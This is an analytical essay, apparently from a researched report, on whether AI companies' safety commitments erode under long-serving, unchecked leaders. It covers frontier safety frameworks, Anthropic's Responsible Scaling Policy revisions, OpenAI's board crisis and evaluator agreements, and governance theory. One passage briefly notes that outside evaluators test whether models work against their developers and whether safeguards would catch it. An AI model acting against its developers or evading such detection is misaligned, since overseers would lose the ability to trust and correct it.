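# Do safety commitments erode under long-serving leaders without external checks?

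## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

The claim is that organisations tend to weaken or get round their safety commitments when the same leaders stay in charge of those commitments for years and nobody outside can inspect or overrule them. This is a causal claim about organisations in general, so evidence for or against it could come from a chemical company, a town hall or a monastery. One rival view attributes the weakening to competition, which puts the same pressure on new and long-serving leaders. Another holds that long-serving leaders are the most likely to keep a commitment, because they identify with its purpose.

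The question arises for AI companies because they mostly write, interpret and amend their own safety rules. They publish these rules as frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for particular model capabilities. For example, a company might test whether a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger protections if the model crosses a stated threshold. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with a framework. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve include provisions for revising the framework.

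Governments have so far let AI companies draft their own safety commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets them define its thresholds. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 adds an external auditor but is voluntary, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to be 'SpaceXSI'*. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and classifies the companies' voluntary commitments as self-governance, and as the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems.

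People close to these companies disagree about how much that matters. Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, argued in November 2026 that things are in a bad way if hopes for the future depend on a single person being trustworthy (Infobae, *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología*, 2026). Anthropic took nearly the opposite position in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The prospectus lists competitive pressure, very fast growth and the departure of senior executives among the things that could pull the company away from that mission, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Anthropic therefore treats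 losing its leaders as a risk, whereas the claim examined here is that the risk grows the longer leaders stay.

### Commitments and the ways they change

A safety commitment is a stated promise to limit, test, delay or stop an activity because of the harm it could do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes commitments that differ considerably in how tightly they bind. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", which leaves someone to judge what is sufficient. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise with "may" in it, so the vaguest commitments also leave the least room for their written terms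 to be weakened.

Even when a promise sounds firm, it can be hard to tell exactly what was promised. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in their safety (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Three weeks earlier, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow the frontier only together with the rest of the industry. The two statements are compatible, since a company can hold back an unsafe model without slowing the field, but anyone judging whether Anthropic kept its word must first decide which promise to test.

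Suppose a company promises four weeks of outside testing before every release. Erosion is a change in the text or practice of the commitment that reduces protection. The company might cut the four weeks to one, or openly start treating them as a target rather than a requirement. Circumvention is avoiding what the commitment requires without changing its text. The company might call a release to a million users a "preview" and say that previews fall outside the rule. Correction is removing a flawed requirement while keeping or improving the protection. If the testers had enough time but lacked access to the model, the company might replace the four-week requirement with full access and let the testers decide when they have finished.

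On the day of the announcement, erosion and correction can look much the same. Both delete a rule, and a company can present either as an improvement. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the company publish a reason?
2. Did equal protection replace what the company removed?
3. Did the change come just as the rule began to bind?
4. Who approved it?

Replacement matters most because, by definition, it separates correction from erosion. The other answers are circumstantial evidence, useful when people dispute whether the new protection equals the old. A published reason is easy to give, but a specific one (the test raises false alarms, the testers lacked access) gives outsiders something to check. Approval by the executive whose product the rule was delaying is weaker evidence than approval by someone with no stake in the release.

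The timing of a change to a safety rule can suggest erosion, but it is easy to read too much into it. A rule about dangerous capabilities barely constrains a company until one of its models comes near the threshold, so a company that regrets the rule has little motive to change it before then. Defects in a rule also tend to show up the first time anyone has to apply it. A change at that moment could therefore mean that the company is weakening its commitment or fixing a flawed rule, and only the replacement rule can show which.

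Every framework on METR's list provides for revision, so a new version is not by itself evidence for or against erosion. In a long rewrite, such as Anthropic's in 2026, the questions have to be asked of each clause separately, because the same document can correct one rule and erode another.

### What counts as an external check

Circumventing a commitment leaves its text unchanged, so nobody will find it by comparing versions. Someone has to be able to look at what the company does. An external check is a person or body that meets four tests: the leaders do not appoint it, it can see the facts, it has the power to act on them, and the leaders cannot abolish it.

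These tests overlap with an older account of accountability that Rost takes from Bovens. It requires that outsiders can observe the conduct (information), that a competent body can demand a justification (debate), and that this body can impose consequences (judgment). The tests about seeing the facts and being able to act correspond to information and judgment. The tests about appointment and abolition cover the body's independence, because without it leaders could take away the body's other powers when those became inconvenient.

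Rost rates accountability as strong for the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI, because the agency reviews a device before sale, keeps a database of adverse events and can withdraw its authorisation. He rates it as strained for COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk of reoffending for American courts, partly because trade-secret claims prevent would-be reviewers from seeing the facts. These are one analyst's judgments, as he points out, and another might rate the borderline cases differently.

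A published policy is not enough to meet the test of access to facts, because it records what a company intends to do. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the AI researcher Christiano (2026) wrote that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". An outside body can apply that standard only if it can inspect test results and release decisions for itself.

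The test about abolition has to concern power in practice as well as on paper, because a board can have the authority to dismiss a leader and still lose its members for using it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its board kept control when the company took in investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Four days later it agreed to have him back, and most of the directors who had removed him afterwards left, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Much of the staff had threatened to follow him out, as Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia* reports. A voluntary auditor has a simpler weakness, because the company can choose to leave the arrangement.

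### Years in office, votes and teams

"The same leaders" can mean that one chief executive has held the post for many years, that a founder has enough votes to block their own removal, or that the wider leadership team has stayed together. People often treat these as the same thing, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

Entrenchment is a leader's growing security against removal, regardless of performance. Long tenure does not guarantee it. Jensen Huang left the chip-maker Nvidia in November 2026 after 33 years in charge, a departure that Hindustan Times called an ouster. Voting control can provide much of this security from the start. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them, although a separate trust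 elects most of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, linked the structure to those of earlier founder-controlled companies. Amodei shares this power with the other founders, as each of the seven has one vote in deciding how to use the 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

A company can keep the same chief executive while the team below changes. Altman still leads OpenAI, but most of its original founders have left. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026) reported that Simo, its head of product and business, also left after a short tenure to recover from an illness. Anthropic, by contrast, still has its entire founding team.

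Google DeepMind shows how poorly a change in the leader's title can track changes in the team. Demis Hassabis had led it since April 2023, when Google formed it from two research groups (*Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*). In August 2026 he became its chair and handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, as he and Sundar Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Measured by title, the leader's tenure reset to zero. But Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind since 2012, and Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that he was already running it from day to day. Other senior people left around then, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean after 27 years (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). A study that coded the year as "new leader" would record a complete change at the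 top and miss both Kavukcuoglu's continuity and the other departures.

The table below shows the position at five developers in late 2026. METR dates the earliest framework to September 2023 and lists all five companies as having one by December 2025. xAI's founding date comes from Cybernews' *"Super intelligence" fan Elon Musk promises to rename SpaceXAI* (2026), and its name change comes from Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

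| Company | Leader | Time in charge | First frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Since before November 2023, apart from four days that month | Between September 2023 and December 2025, by then at version 2 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Co-founded the company in 2021 | September 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Since August 2026 | Between September 2023 and December 2025, by then at version 3.0 |
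| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Since the company began as Facebook | Between September 2023 and December 2025 |
| xAI (SpaceXAI since July 2026) | Elon Musk, chief executive | Founded the company in 2023 | Between September 2023 and December 2025 |

Four of the five companies still have the leader who was in charge when their first framework appeared, and the fifth changed its leader only in August 2026. No framework was much more than three years old at the end of that year. Hardly any company has kept a framework under both an old leader and a new one, so there is very little to compare.

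### What the claim predicts

If the claim is right, safety commitments should erode more the longer a leader serves, and the increase should be largest where there are no external checks. "Short" and "long" are relative in the table that follows because no natural cutoff separates them.

| | External check | No external check |
|---|---|---|
| Short tenure | Least erosion | Some erosion |
| Long tenure | Slightly more than under a new leader | Most erosion |

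If the claim is true, a long-serving leader should increase erosion more where there is no external check (the right-hand column) than where there is one (the left-hand column). If long tenure did equal damage in both cases, it might still be a problem, but checks would not fix it.

If the competition view is right, the two rows should look alike, with new and long-serving leaders who face the same rivals giving up the same commitments at about the same time. Checks could still reduce erosion, but mainly if they bound every competitor at once, since a check on only one company would put it at a disadvantage and give it a reason to evade the check.

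Stewardship theory holds that leaders often identify with an organisation's purpose and serve it best when trusted with authority. If so, erosion should be lower under long-serving leaders, and lowest when they are free of checks, which is where the claim predicts the most erosion. The leader to worry about would be a new one with no checks and no history with the commitment.

One case of a long-serving, unchecked leader dropping a promise proves little. It counts against stewardship, but competition explains it just as well as long tenure or a lack of checks. Better evidence would come from companies that face the same rivals but whose leaders have served for different lengths of time, or from an organisation that changed its leader while keeping the same checks.

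Even then, the evidence could mislead in several ways. Causation could run backwards, because a leader who drops costly safety rules may get better results and keep the job longer. In AI, models also become more capable every year that a chief executive stays, and thresholds that once seemed remote begin to constrain the company. Erosion would then rise with tenure even if tenure didn't cause it.

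The last difficulty biases the evidence in the opposite direction. Without external checks, outsiders see less of whether leaders keep their commitments. A long-serving leader without checks may have the cleanest record because nobody was in a position to write down the lapses. Counts of known breaches will therefore tend to understate erosion among these leaders, where it should be greatest if the claim is true, and a low count is weak evidence that they kept their commitments.

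## The case that long tenure without checks weakens commitments

A leader can make a safety commitment sincerely and still drop it years later, so people can worry about long-serving, unchecked leaders without assuming bad faith. They point to what can change while the same person stays in charge: how much must be given up to keep the promise, the chance that someone notices a breach, the chance that anyone can punish it, and the leader's own view of the risks.

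### When keeping the promise stops paying

Incentive drift is a gradual change in what leaders gain or lose by keeping a commitment. Let c be the cost to the leader of keeping a promise, L the loss the leader suffers if someone detects and punishes a breach, and p the chance of that happening. A leader who cares about nothing else keeps the promise as long as

p × L > c

The left-hand side is the expected loss from a breach. The company that promised four weeks of outside testing before every release can serve as an example, with invented numbers. In the early years a month's delay does little harm, so c is 10. The leader would lose 40 if punished, and a breach has an even chance of being punished, so the expected loss is 20. Skipping the tests would save only 10, so the leader runs them.

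Some years later the company has many more customers, so a month's delay costs 60. A scandal would also do more damage, so L has risen to 100. But p, the probability of that loss, has fallen to 0.2. The expected loss from skipping the tests is therefore 20, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the leader skips them. If an outside check held p at 0.7, the expected loss would be 70, and the leader would run the tests as promised.

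| Situation (all numbers invented) | p | L | p × L | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | Kept |
| Later, without an outside check | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 60 | Dropped |
| Later, with an outside check | 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 60 | Kept |
| Early years, but c alone rises | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 60 | Dropped |
| Early years, but p alone falls | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 10 | Dropped |

The last two rows show how this view differs from the competition view. Competition raises c as much in a leader's first month as in the twentieth year, and a rise in c can lead the leader to break the promise even if oversight is unchanged. A fall in p can have the same effect, even if no rival ever appears. People who blame long tenure without checks mostly have this fall in mind, because a leader who stays for years has time to bring it about, deliberately or not.

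The leader keeps the promise only if p is greater than c divided by L. That threshold rises from 0.25 in the early years to 0.6 later, so the original level of oversight, with p at 0.5, would no longer be enough. A check that worked for a small company may have to get stronger as the company grows. If c ever exceeds L, no amount of inspection will help, because even certain punishment would hurt the leader less than keeping the promise. The remedy would then be to raise the penalty or reduce the burden of keeping the promise, for instance by holding rivals to the same rule.

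Tenure can also affect c, the personal cost to the leader. Someone who has spent fifteen years building a company may have most of their wealth and reputation tied to its growth. Shareholdings show only part of this cost. Altman has no stake in OpenAI, and in November 2026 he said this had been a mistake because it confused people about his motives (Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026)). A leader without shares can still lose influence, or the chance to carry out a life's project, if the company falls behind.

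If incentive drift is at work, we would expect a company to break its safety commitments when keeping them would cost it a lot of money. For example, it would run its tests in full for a minor update but cut them short for a product that investors are waiting for. Competition would produce the same pattern, however, so to distinguish the two, an observer would also need to know what a newly appointed leader did when facing a similar delay.

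### Who is left to report a breach

Reduced observability means that people outside the leadership become less able to tell whether a commitment is being kept. Ordinary staffing can cause it. If a company has ten senior posts and two fall vacant each year, then after five years the chief executive may have chosen everyone who holds one, including the head of safety and the lawyer who decides what to disclose. This doesn't require cronyism, because leaders tend to hire people whose judgement they respect, and they can easily come to respect the judgement of people who agree with them.

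Departures also tend to weaken commitments. An employee who thinks the company is applying a safety rule too loosely has more reason to leave than a colleague who thinks the company is applying it well. When that employee leaves, the company loses someone who objected and who knew how the rule had been applied.

Small changes of this kind can have a large effect on p. Suppose three people know about a breach, each has an independent one-in-five chance of reporting it, and any report leads to punishment. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 49 per cent. If two of them leave and their successors would never report it, the chance drops to 20 per cent. This is roughly the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 in the model, and it can happen without anyone ordering a cover-up. There is evidence from outside AI that such appointments matter. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015) linked executives appointed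 during a chief executive's tenure to a higher risk of corporate fraud.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, described something similar in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*. She told the Swiss broadcaster that the board did not receive the information it needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing. She had already said in a 2024 interview, covered by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But she explained the episode to SRF by saying that AI companies decide quickly because they are under strong competitive pressure. If she is right, a new chief executive under the same pressure might not have told the board either.

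OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in autumn 2026 is also hard to interpret. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang say the company used pretexts to fire them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, sided with the employees and argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings expose the risk of self-regulation.

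If the employees are right, the firings are an example of a company becoming harder for outsiders to observe. If OpenAI is right, the firings are weak evidence about its safety commitments, though they could still make other staff more cautious about talking to outsiders. In the short run the dispute gave outsiders more information, because all three employees took their concerns to the press.

A drop in internal complaints is weak evidence that problems have become harder to see, because there may be less to complain about. Stronger evidence would be an outside inspection that found serious problems no internal report had mentioned, or a company publishing less about its tests as its models became more capable.

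On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose staff will assess its models from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may say so.

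These agreements should make it harder to hide a problem with a model. They are less suited to catching a broken promise, because Apollo's task is to find out whether models work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. The terms Mowshowitz quotes cover access and publication, but not the power to stop a release. He welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

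### How success weakens a board

The value of p depends on whether outsiders can punish a breach as well as whether they detect it. If they detect a quarter of breaches and punish 80 per cent of those, p is 0.2. Perfect inspection would raise it to 0.8, and with the later numbers in the table the leader would keep the promise, by 80 to 60. If outsiders at a second company detect 80 per cent of breaches but punish only a quarter of those, p is again 0.2. Perfect inspection would raise it only to 0.25, and the leader would still drop the promise, by 25 to 60, because the problem at this company is entrenchment.

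The best-known account of how entrenchment develops is *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998). Hermalin and Weisbach wanted to explain how boards can be effective monitors when chief executives have a say in choosing the directors. In their model, nobody knows at first how able a chief executive is, and the directors estimate his ability from the company's results. They then bargain with him, openly or tacitly, over who will fill board vacancies. His bargaining power depends on how much better the directors think he is than his potential replacements.

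Suppose a new chief executive asks for a friend on the board. The directors have no reason to think she would be hard to replace, so they can refuse at little risk. After five excellent years, they think she is worth 50 more to the company than the best available successor. She asks again, and they expect the loss of oversight to cost the company 10. If she might resign over a refusal, agreeing looks sensible. After a few vacancies are filled this way, several directors would rather not question her, even though some of them may meet the formal definition of independence.

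In this account, directors act reasonably when they watch a chief executive less closely once results suggest that a replacement would do worse. But company results mainly show whether someone can run a profitable business, and are much weaker evidence of whether that person keeps safety commitments that hold the business back. A board that reduces its oversight because profits are good also watches the safety tests less closely, even though it may have learned nothing about them.

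In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, boards weaken because chief executives succeed, rather than because they stay for many years. A chief executive who disappoints should face a more independent board or lose the job. Long-serving chief executives gain power largely because those who last tend to be those who did well. If this mechanism causes erosion, boards should become friendlier after good results and stricter after bad ones, and safety commitments should weaken after friendly directors are appointed. If boards weakened at the same rate under successful and unsuccessful leaders, that weakening would need another explanation.

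Events at Nvidia in November 2026 partly fit the bargaining account. When Jensen Huang left, the company named its chief financial officer interim chief executive and began looking for a permanent successor, without explaining his departure (中国企业家杂志). Huang soon returned. A columnist who had welcomed his removal as a first sign of accountability in the industry then wrote in Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* that corporate governance in technology was "on life support".

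A board with no permanent successor ready is in a weak position against someone with 33 years in the job. But the columnist also hinted that Huang's loyalty to President Trump had helped him, and Hermalin and Weisbach's model does not include political support of that kind. Nothing in these accounts connects the episode to a safety commitment, so it is evidence only of how hard such leaders are to remove.

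### Attachment to an early formula

The model of p, L and c assumes that leaders know the three values. In practice they have to estimate them, and their estimates may get worse. Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi set out one way in which this could happen in *The Seasons of a CEO's Tenure* (1991). They divided a chief executive's time in office into five seasons:

1. In the response to the mandate, the new leader does what the board hired them to do and tries to show early results.
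2. During experimentation, the leader has a secure enough footing to try other approaches.
3. The leader then selects an enduring theme, a settled idea of how the company should compete and operate.
4. In the season of convergence, the leader makes a series of smaller changes that reinforce the theme.
5. Some leaders stay long enough to reach dysfunction, when their interest in the work fades but their power remains high.

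Over these seasons, the leader's knowledge of the job grows quickly at first and then levels off, while their power keeps increasing. The leader relies on fewer sources of information, and other people increasingly filter what reaches the leader. Towards the end, the leader grows more attached to what Hambrick and Fukutomi call a paradigm, which is a view of how the world works and a favoured set of methods. They expected company performance to rise during the early seasons and fall in the late ones. Their theory is built from earlier research and concerns business performance, so applying it to safety is an extension.

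A leader who has heard many warnings and seen no disaster may come to think that a breach would do little harm. In the earlier example of the company with an outside check, p is 0.7, L is 100 and c is 60. The expected loss from a breach is 70, which is more than c, so the leader should keep the promise. If the leader wrongly believes that L is 80, the expected loss seems to be only 56, which is less than c, and the leader breaks the promise. The check is working as intended but does not deter someone who underestimates the loss, so it would have to stop the release itself. Repeated small departures from a rule can also come to seem acceptable, a process known as normalisation of deviance, although this can happen under leaders of any tenure.

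Asked why so many of OpenAI's early leaders had left to build competing companies, Altman said that many people come to trust only themselves with this technology because the stakes are so high (Infobae). The interviewer had named Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, among others, and Altman is not a neutral witness about his competitors. Still, someone who held this belief for years could accept almost any relaxation of a safety rule, because shortening a test can seem cautious if the worst outcome is somebody else building the technology first.

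A fixed outlook may instead protect a commitment if testing before release was part of the leader's original formula. The greater danger then is that the rule goes out of date. A test designed for chatbots may reveal little about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. This is not erosion by the definition used here, because neither the text nor the practice has changed, but the public is less protected. An observer would see few corrections, little change among the leader's advisers, and defences of the old rule that cite conditions from several years ago.

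### Michels and the organisation that serves its leaders

The oldest argument of this kind comes from Robert Michels, a sociologist and former member of the German Social Democratic Party. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that organisation itself caused socialist parties committed to democracy to end up under the control of a few leaders. Thousands of members cannot run a party together, so they delegate the work to leaders, who become skilled at it, control the party's money and newspapers, and know things that other members do not. Members come to depend on these leaders and seldom try to replace them. Over time the leaders acquire an interest in keeping their posts and preserving the organisation, and the party grows more cautious about anything that might endanger either, including the pursuit of its original aims.

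Michels based his iron law of oligarchy on political parties that had formal checks on their leaders. Members could vote leaders out, but they lacked the information, experience and organisation to use that power. A company's board can be in much the same position.

The main objection to Michels's iron law of oligarchy is that it does not always hold. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman examined the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union in which two internal parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. Printers formed a close community with its own clubs and newspapers, so critics of the leadership could organise outside its control. Officials earned little more than working printers, and those who lost an election returned to a respected trade. These conditions were unusual, and the book confirms that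 oligarchy is common, but it also gives reason to treat the law as a tendency that depends on circumstances. The conditions that prevented oligarchy in this union were much like an external check, since the opposition had its own information and a real chance of removing the leaders.

Only part of Michels's argument applies to companies. Employees do not elect a chief executive, so a company has no democracy to lose in his sense, but it can still depend on leaders who know more than anyone else. When an interviewer reminded Altman that 700 employees had threatened to resign after the board dismissed him in 2023, he replied that their support was not about him in particular and came from having brought together people with a shared mission (Infobae). Michels would have expected a leader to say this. It could also be true, and outsiders cannot tell from a threat to resign whether staff are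 loyal to the person or to the mission.

### Who makes this argument about AI companies

Toner has made the broadest version of the argument. In a November 2026 interview with Nilay Patel on The Verge's podcast Decoder, she warned against relying on one trustworthy person. She said her position on whether Altman can be trusted was clear, and that she wants different structures that involve more people and perspectives (Infobae). By this argument, a particular leader's honesty matters little, because an arrangement that works only under an honest leader is a poor one.

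Toner is an interested party because she voted to dismiss Altman, and she told Patel that she would do it again. But she has argued along these lines for some time. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) describes a May 2024 article in The Economist in which she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, discussed how profit incentives affect AI companies and concluded that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance was not enough without regulation. She told SRF that companies should disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and that they should let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim. In the model, both measures raise the chance that someone detects a breach.

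Toner argues against unchecked power, and her argument would apply to a chief executive on the first day in the job. Someone could therefore accept everything she says and still doubt that long tenure makes matters worse. She also gives considerable weight to competition. In September 2026 she described the leading AI companies as locked in a race, and asked whether the public could trust any of them to be safe with "a competitor breathing down their neck" (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026)).

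Altman shares the worry about concentrated power but draws a different conclusion. He called it dangerous for one person, company or country to have too much power over the rest, and said it is much better for the world to have several competing AI developers with somewhat different approaches (Infobae). Such competition limits the damage one badly led company can do, but it does much less to make any company keep its promises. Customers who dislike a breach can switch to a rival, which raises L, but only if they hear about the breach. Each additional rival also makes delay more expensive, which raises c. Having several developers could therefore protect the world from a single dominant leader while weakening every developer's safety commitments.

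### The same changes read as experience

The most serious objection to the case against long tenure is that every mechanism in it can also help preserve commitments. The model of p, L and c leaves out any value that leaders place on keeping their word. Suppose a leader has defended a commitment in public for ten years and would find it painful to abandon. In the later, unchecked case, the expected loss from breaking the promise is 20 and the cost of keeping it is 60, so the promise survives if the leader values keeping it at more than 40. Incentive drift can also strengthen a commitment, as a reputation for caution becomes more valuable.

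Long tenure can also improve staffing as well as harm it. A leader who cares about safety will tend to appoint people who care about it, and after many years may know exactly which teams cut corners and which reports to distrust. Outsiders might see less of the company in those years while the leader sees more. Entrenchment can also help, because a chief executive whom investors could dismiss for missing a sales target may rush out a product that a more secure one would hold back for another month of tests. Even in Hambrick and Fukutomi's account, the leader's knowledge of the job increases with time, and a new leader eager for early results could threaten an expensive safety rule more than a long-serving one who is set in their ways.

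Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that all these benefits depend on the leader having good judgement and good intentions, and that an unchecked organisation has no way of dealing with a leader who lacks them. They can also point out that a check need not reduce these benefits much. An experienced leader who keeps a commitment should have little to fear from an inspector, and the inspector's findings would help show whether years in office had improved the leader's judgement or only made others less willing to question it.

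## The case that competition weakens commitments whoever is in charge

On the competition view, even a well-intentioned leader who faces outside inspection is under pressure from rivals, and a successor would soon give up the same commitments. The heads of AI companies often make this argument. Early in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument suits them because it shifts blame for a broken promise from the person who broke it to the whole industry, but it could still be right.

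### Promises that are cheap until the moment comes

Suppose an AI company promises to stop training if its models become dangerous faster than it can protect them. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the promise is immediately worth 30 to the company because it attracts staff, customers and goodwill from governments. There is a one-in-five chance that the company will ever have to stop, and it would lose 100 if it did. The expected loss is 20, which is less than 30, so the promise is worth making.

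Now suppose the company reaches the point where it promised to stop training. It has already hired the staff and won the customers. It would lose the full 100 by stopping, but only some reputation, worth say 40, by breaking the promise. A leader who weighs only these two losses keeps training, even though the company foresaw everything that has happened.

Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan to follow when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will not build dams there. If people build houses anyway, the government will want to build dams to protect the houses, so people who expect this will build despite the announcement.

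This argument doesn't depend on how long a leader has served. The earlier comparison of p × L with c allowed for a rise in the cost of keeping a promise, and here that rise is built into the promise from the start. A new chief executive might even find the promise easier to break, since somebody else made it. Stopping is expensive because rivals can carry on. If every competitor had to stop at the same time, the cost might fall from 100 to 30, and the leader would keep the promise to save a reputation worth 40.

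A company may also drop a promise because it has learned the promise was a bad one. Looking at what the company expected when it made the promise helps tell this apart from time inconsistency.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, before and after

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the best-documented case of an AI company withdrawing a promise of this kind. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were not ready for its models' capabilities. The policy set out numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. ASL-3 covers models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

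Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force until the rewritten version 3.0 (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares what the three texts require.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Pause training until ASL-3 security is in place; withdraw a model or delete it if temporary measures are inadequate | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or if all relevant rivals have strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker |
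| Rivals' conduct | Other companies' dangerous models do not excuse Anthropic's; loosening only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments | Anthropic might lower safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without them; it would then admit the overall risk and press for regulation | No promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone |
| Models that greatly accelerate AI research | Not yet defined | At minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers | Ambitious security research, monitoring and published assessments; state-level security becomes a recommendation to the industry |
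| Preparing for a pause | Manage plans and finances so that the company can afford one | Prepare staff for the possibility | No equivalent clause |
| Reporting | Publish test results where possible | Publish summaries when releasing a model | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models, with outside review in some cases |
| Proceeding because rivals are dangerous too | Covered only by the emergency clause | The board approves lower safeguards after consulting Anthropic's trust | Both the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this argument |

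Anthropic had been loosening its policy before 2026. The footnote in version 2.2 about lowering safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold contradicted the spirit of the 2023 version, which ruled out that excuse in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". In March 2025 the company also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered employees who already had access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company said misuse was more likely to come from users who got round a model's safeguards than from theft. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a critical forum post, pointed out that Claude Opus 4 became the company's first model to trigger ASL-3 protections that same month.

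### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His main argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is that the old rule distorted the company's judgement of its own models. When a test gives a borderline result, the company may have to stop training, perhaps for years, if it decides that the dangerous capability is present, but can continue if it decides that the capability is absent. Karnofsky wrote that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to decide that it was absent, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

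Borderline results were common. Karnofsky describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convince anyone else that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its model would help novices make biological weapons. Nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the model would help them. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that a long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, and that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Karnofsky thought a company that paused alone on evidence like this would appear to be raising a false alarm.

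Karnofsky also thought the company could not meet the next requirements in time without pausing or doing something close to it. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and the policy would then require security good enough to keep out state-backed attackers. He preferred targets that were ambitious but achievable, because he had seen one work. The old ASL-3 rule had led many teams to make the models harder to misuse, and he doubted they would have done so otherwise.

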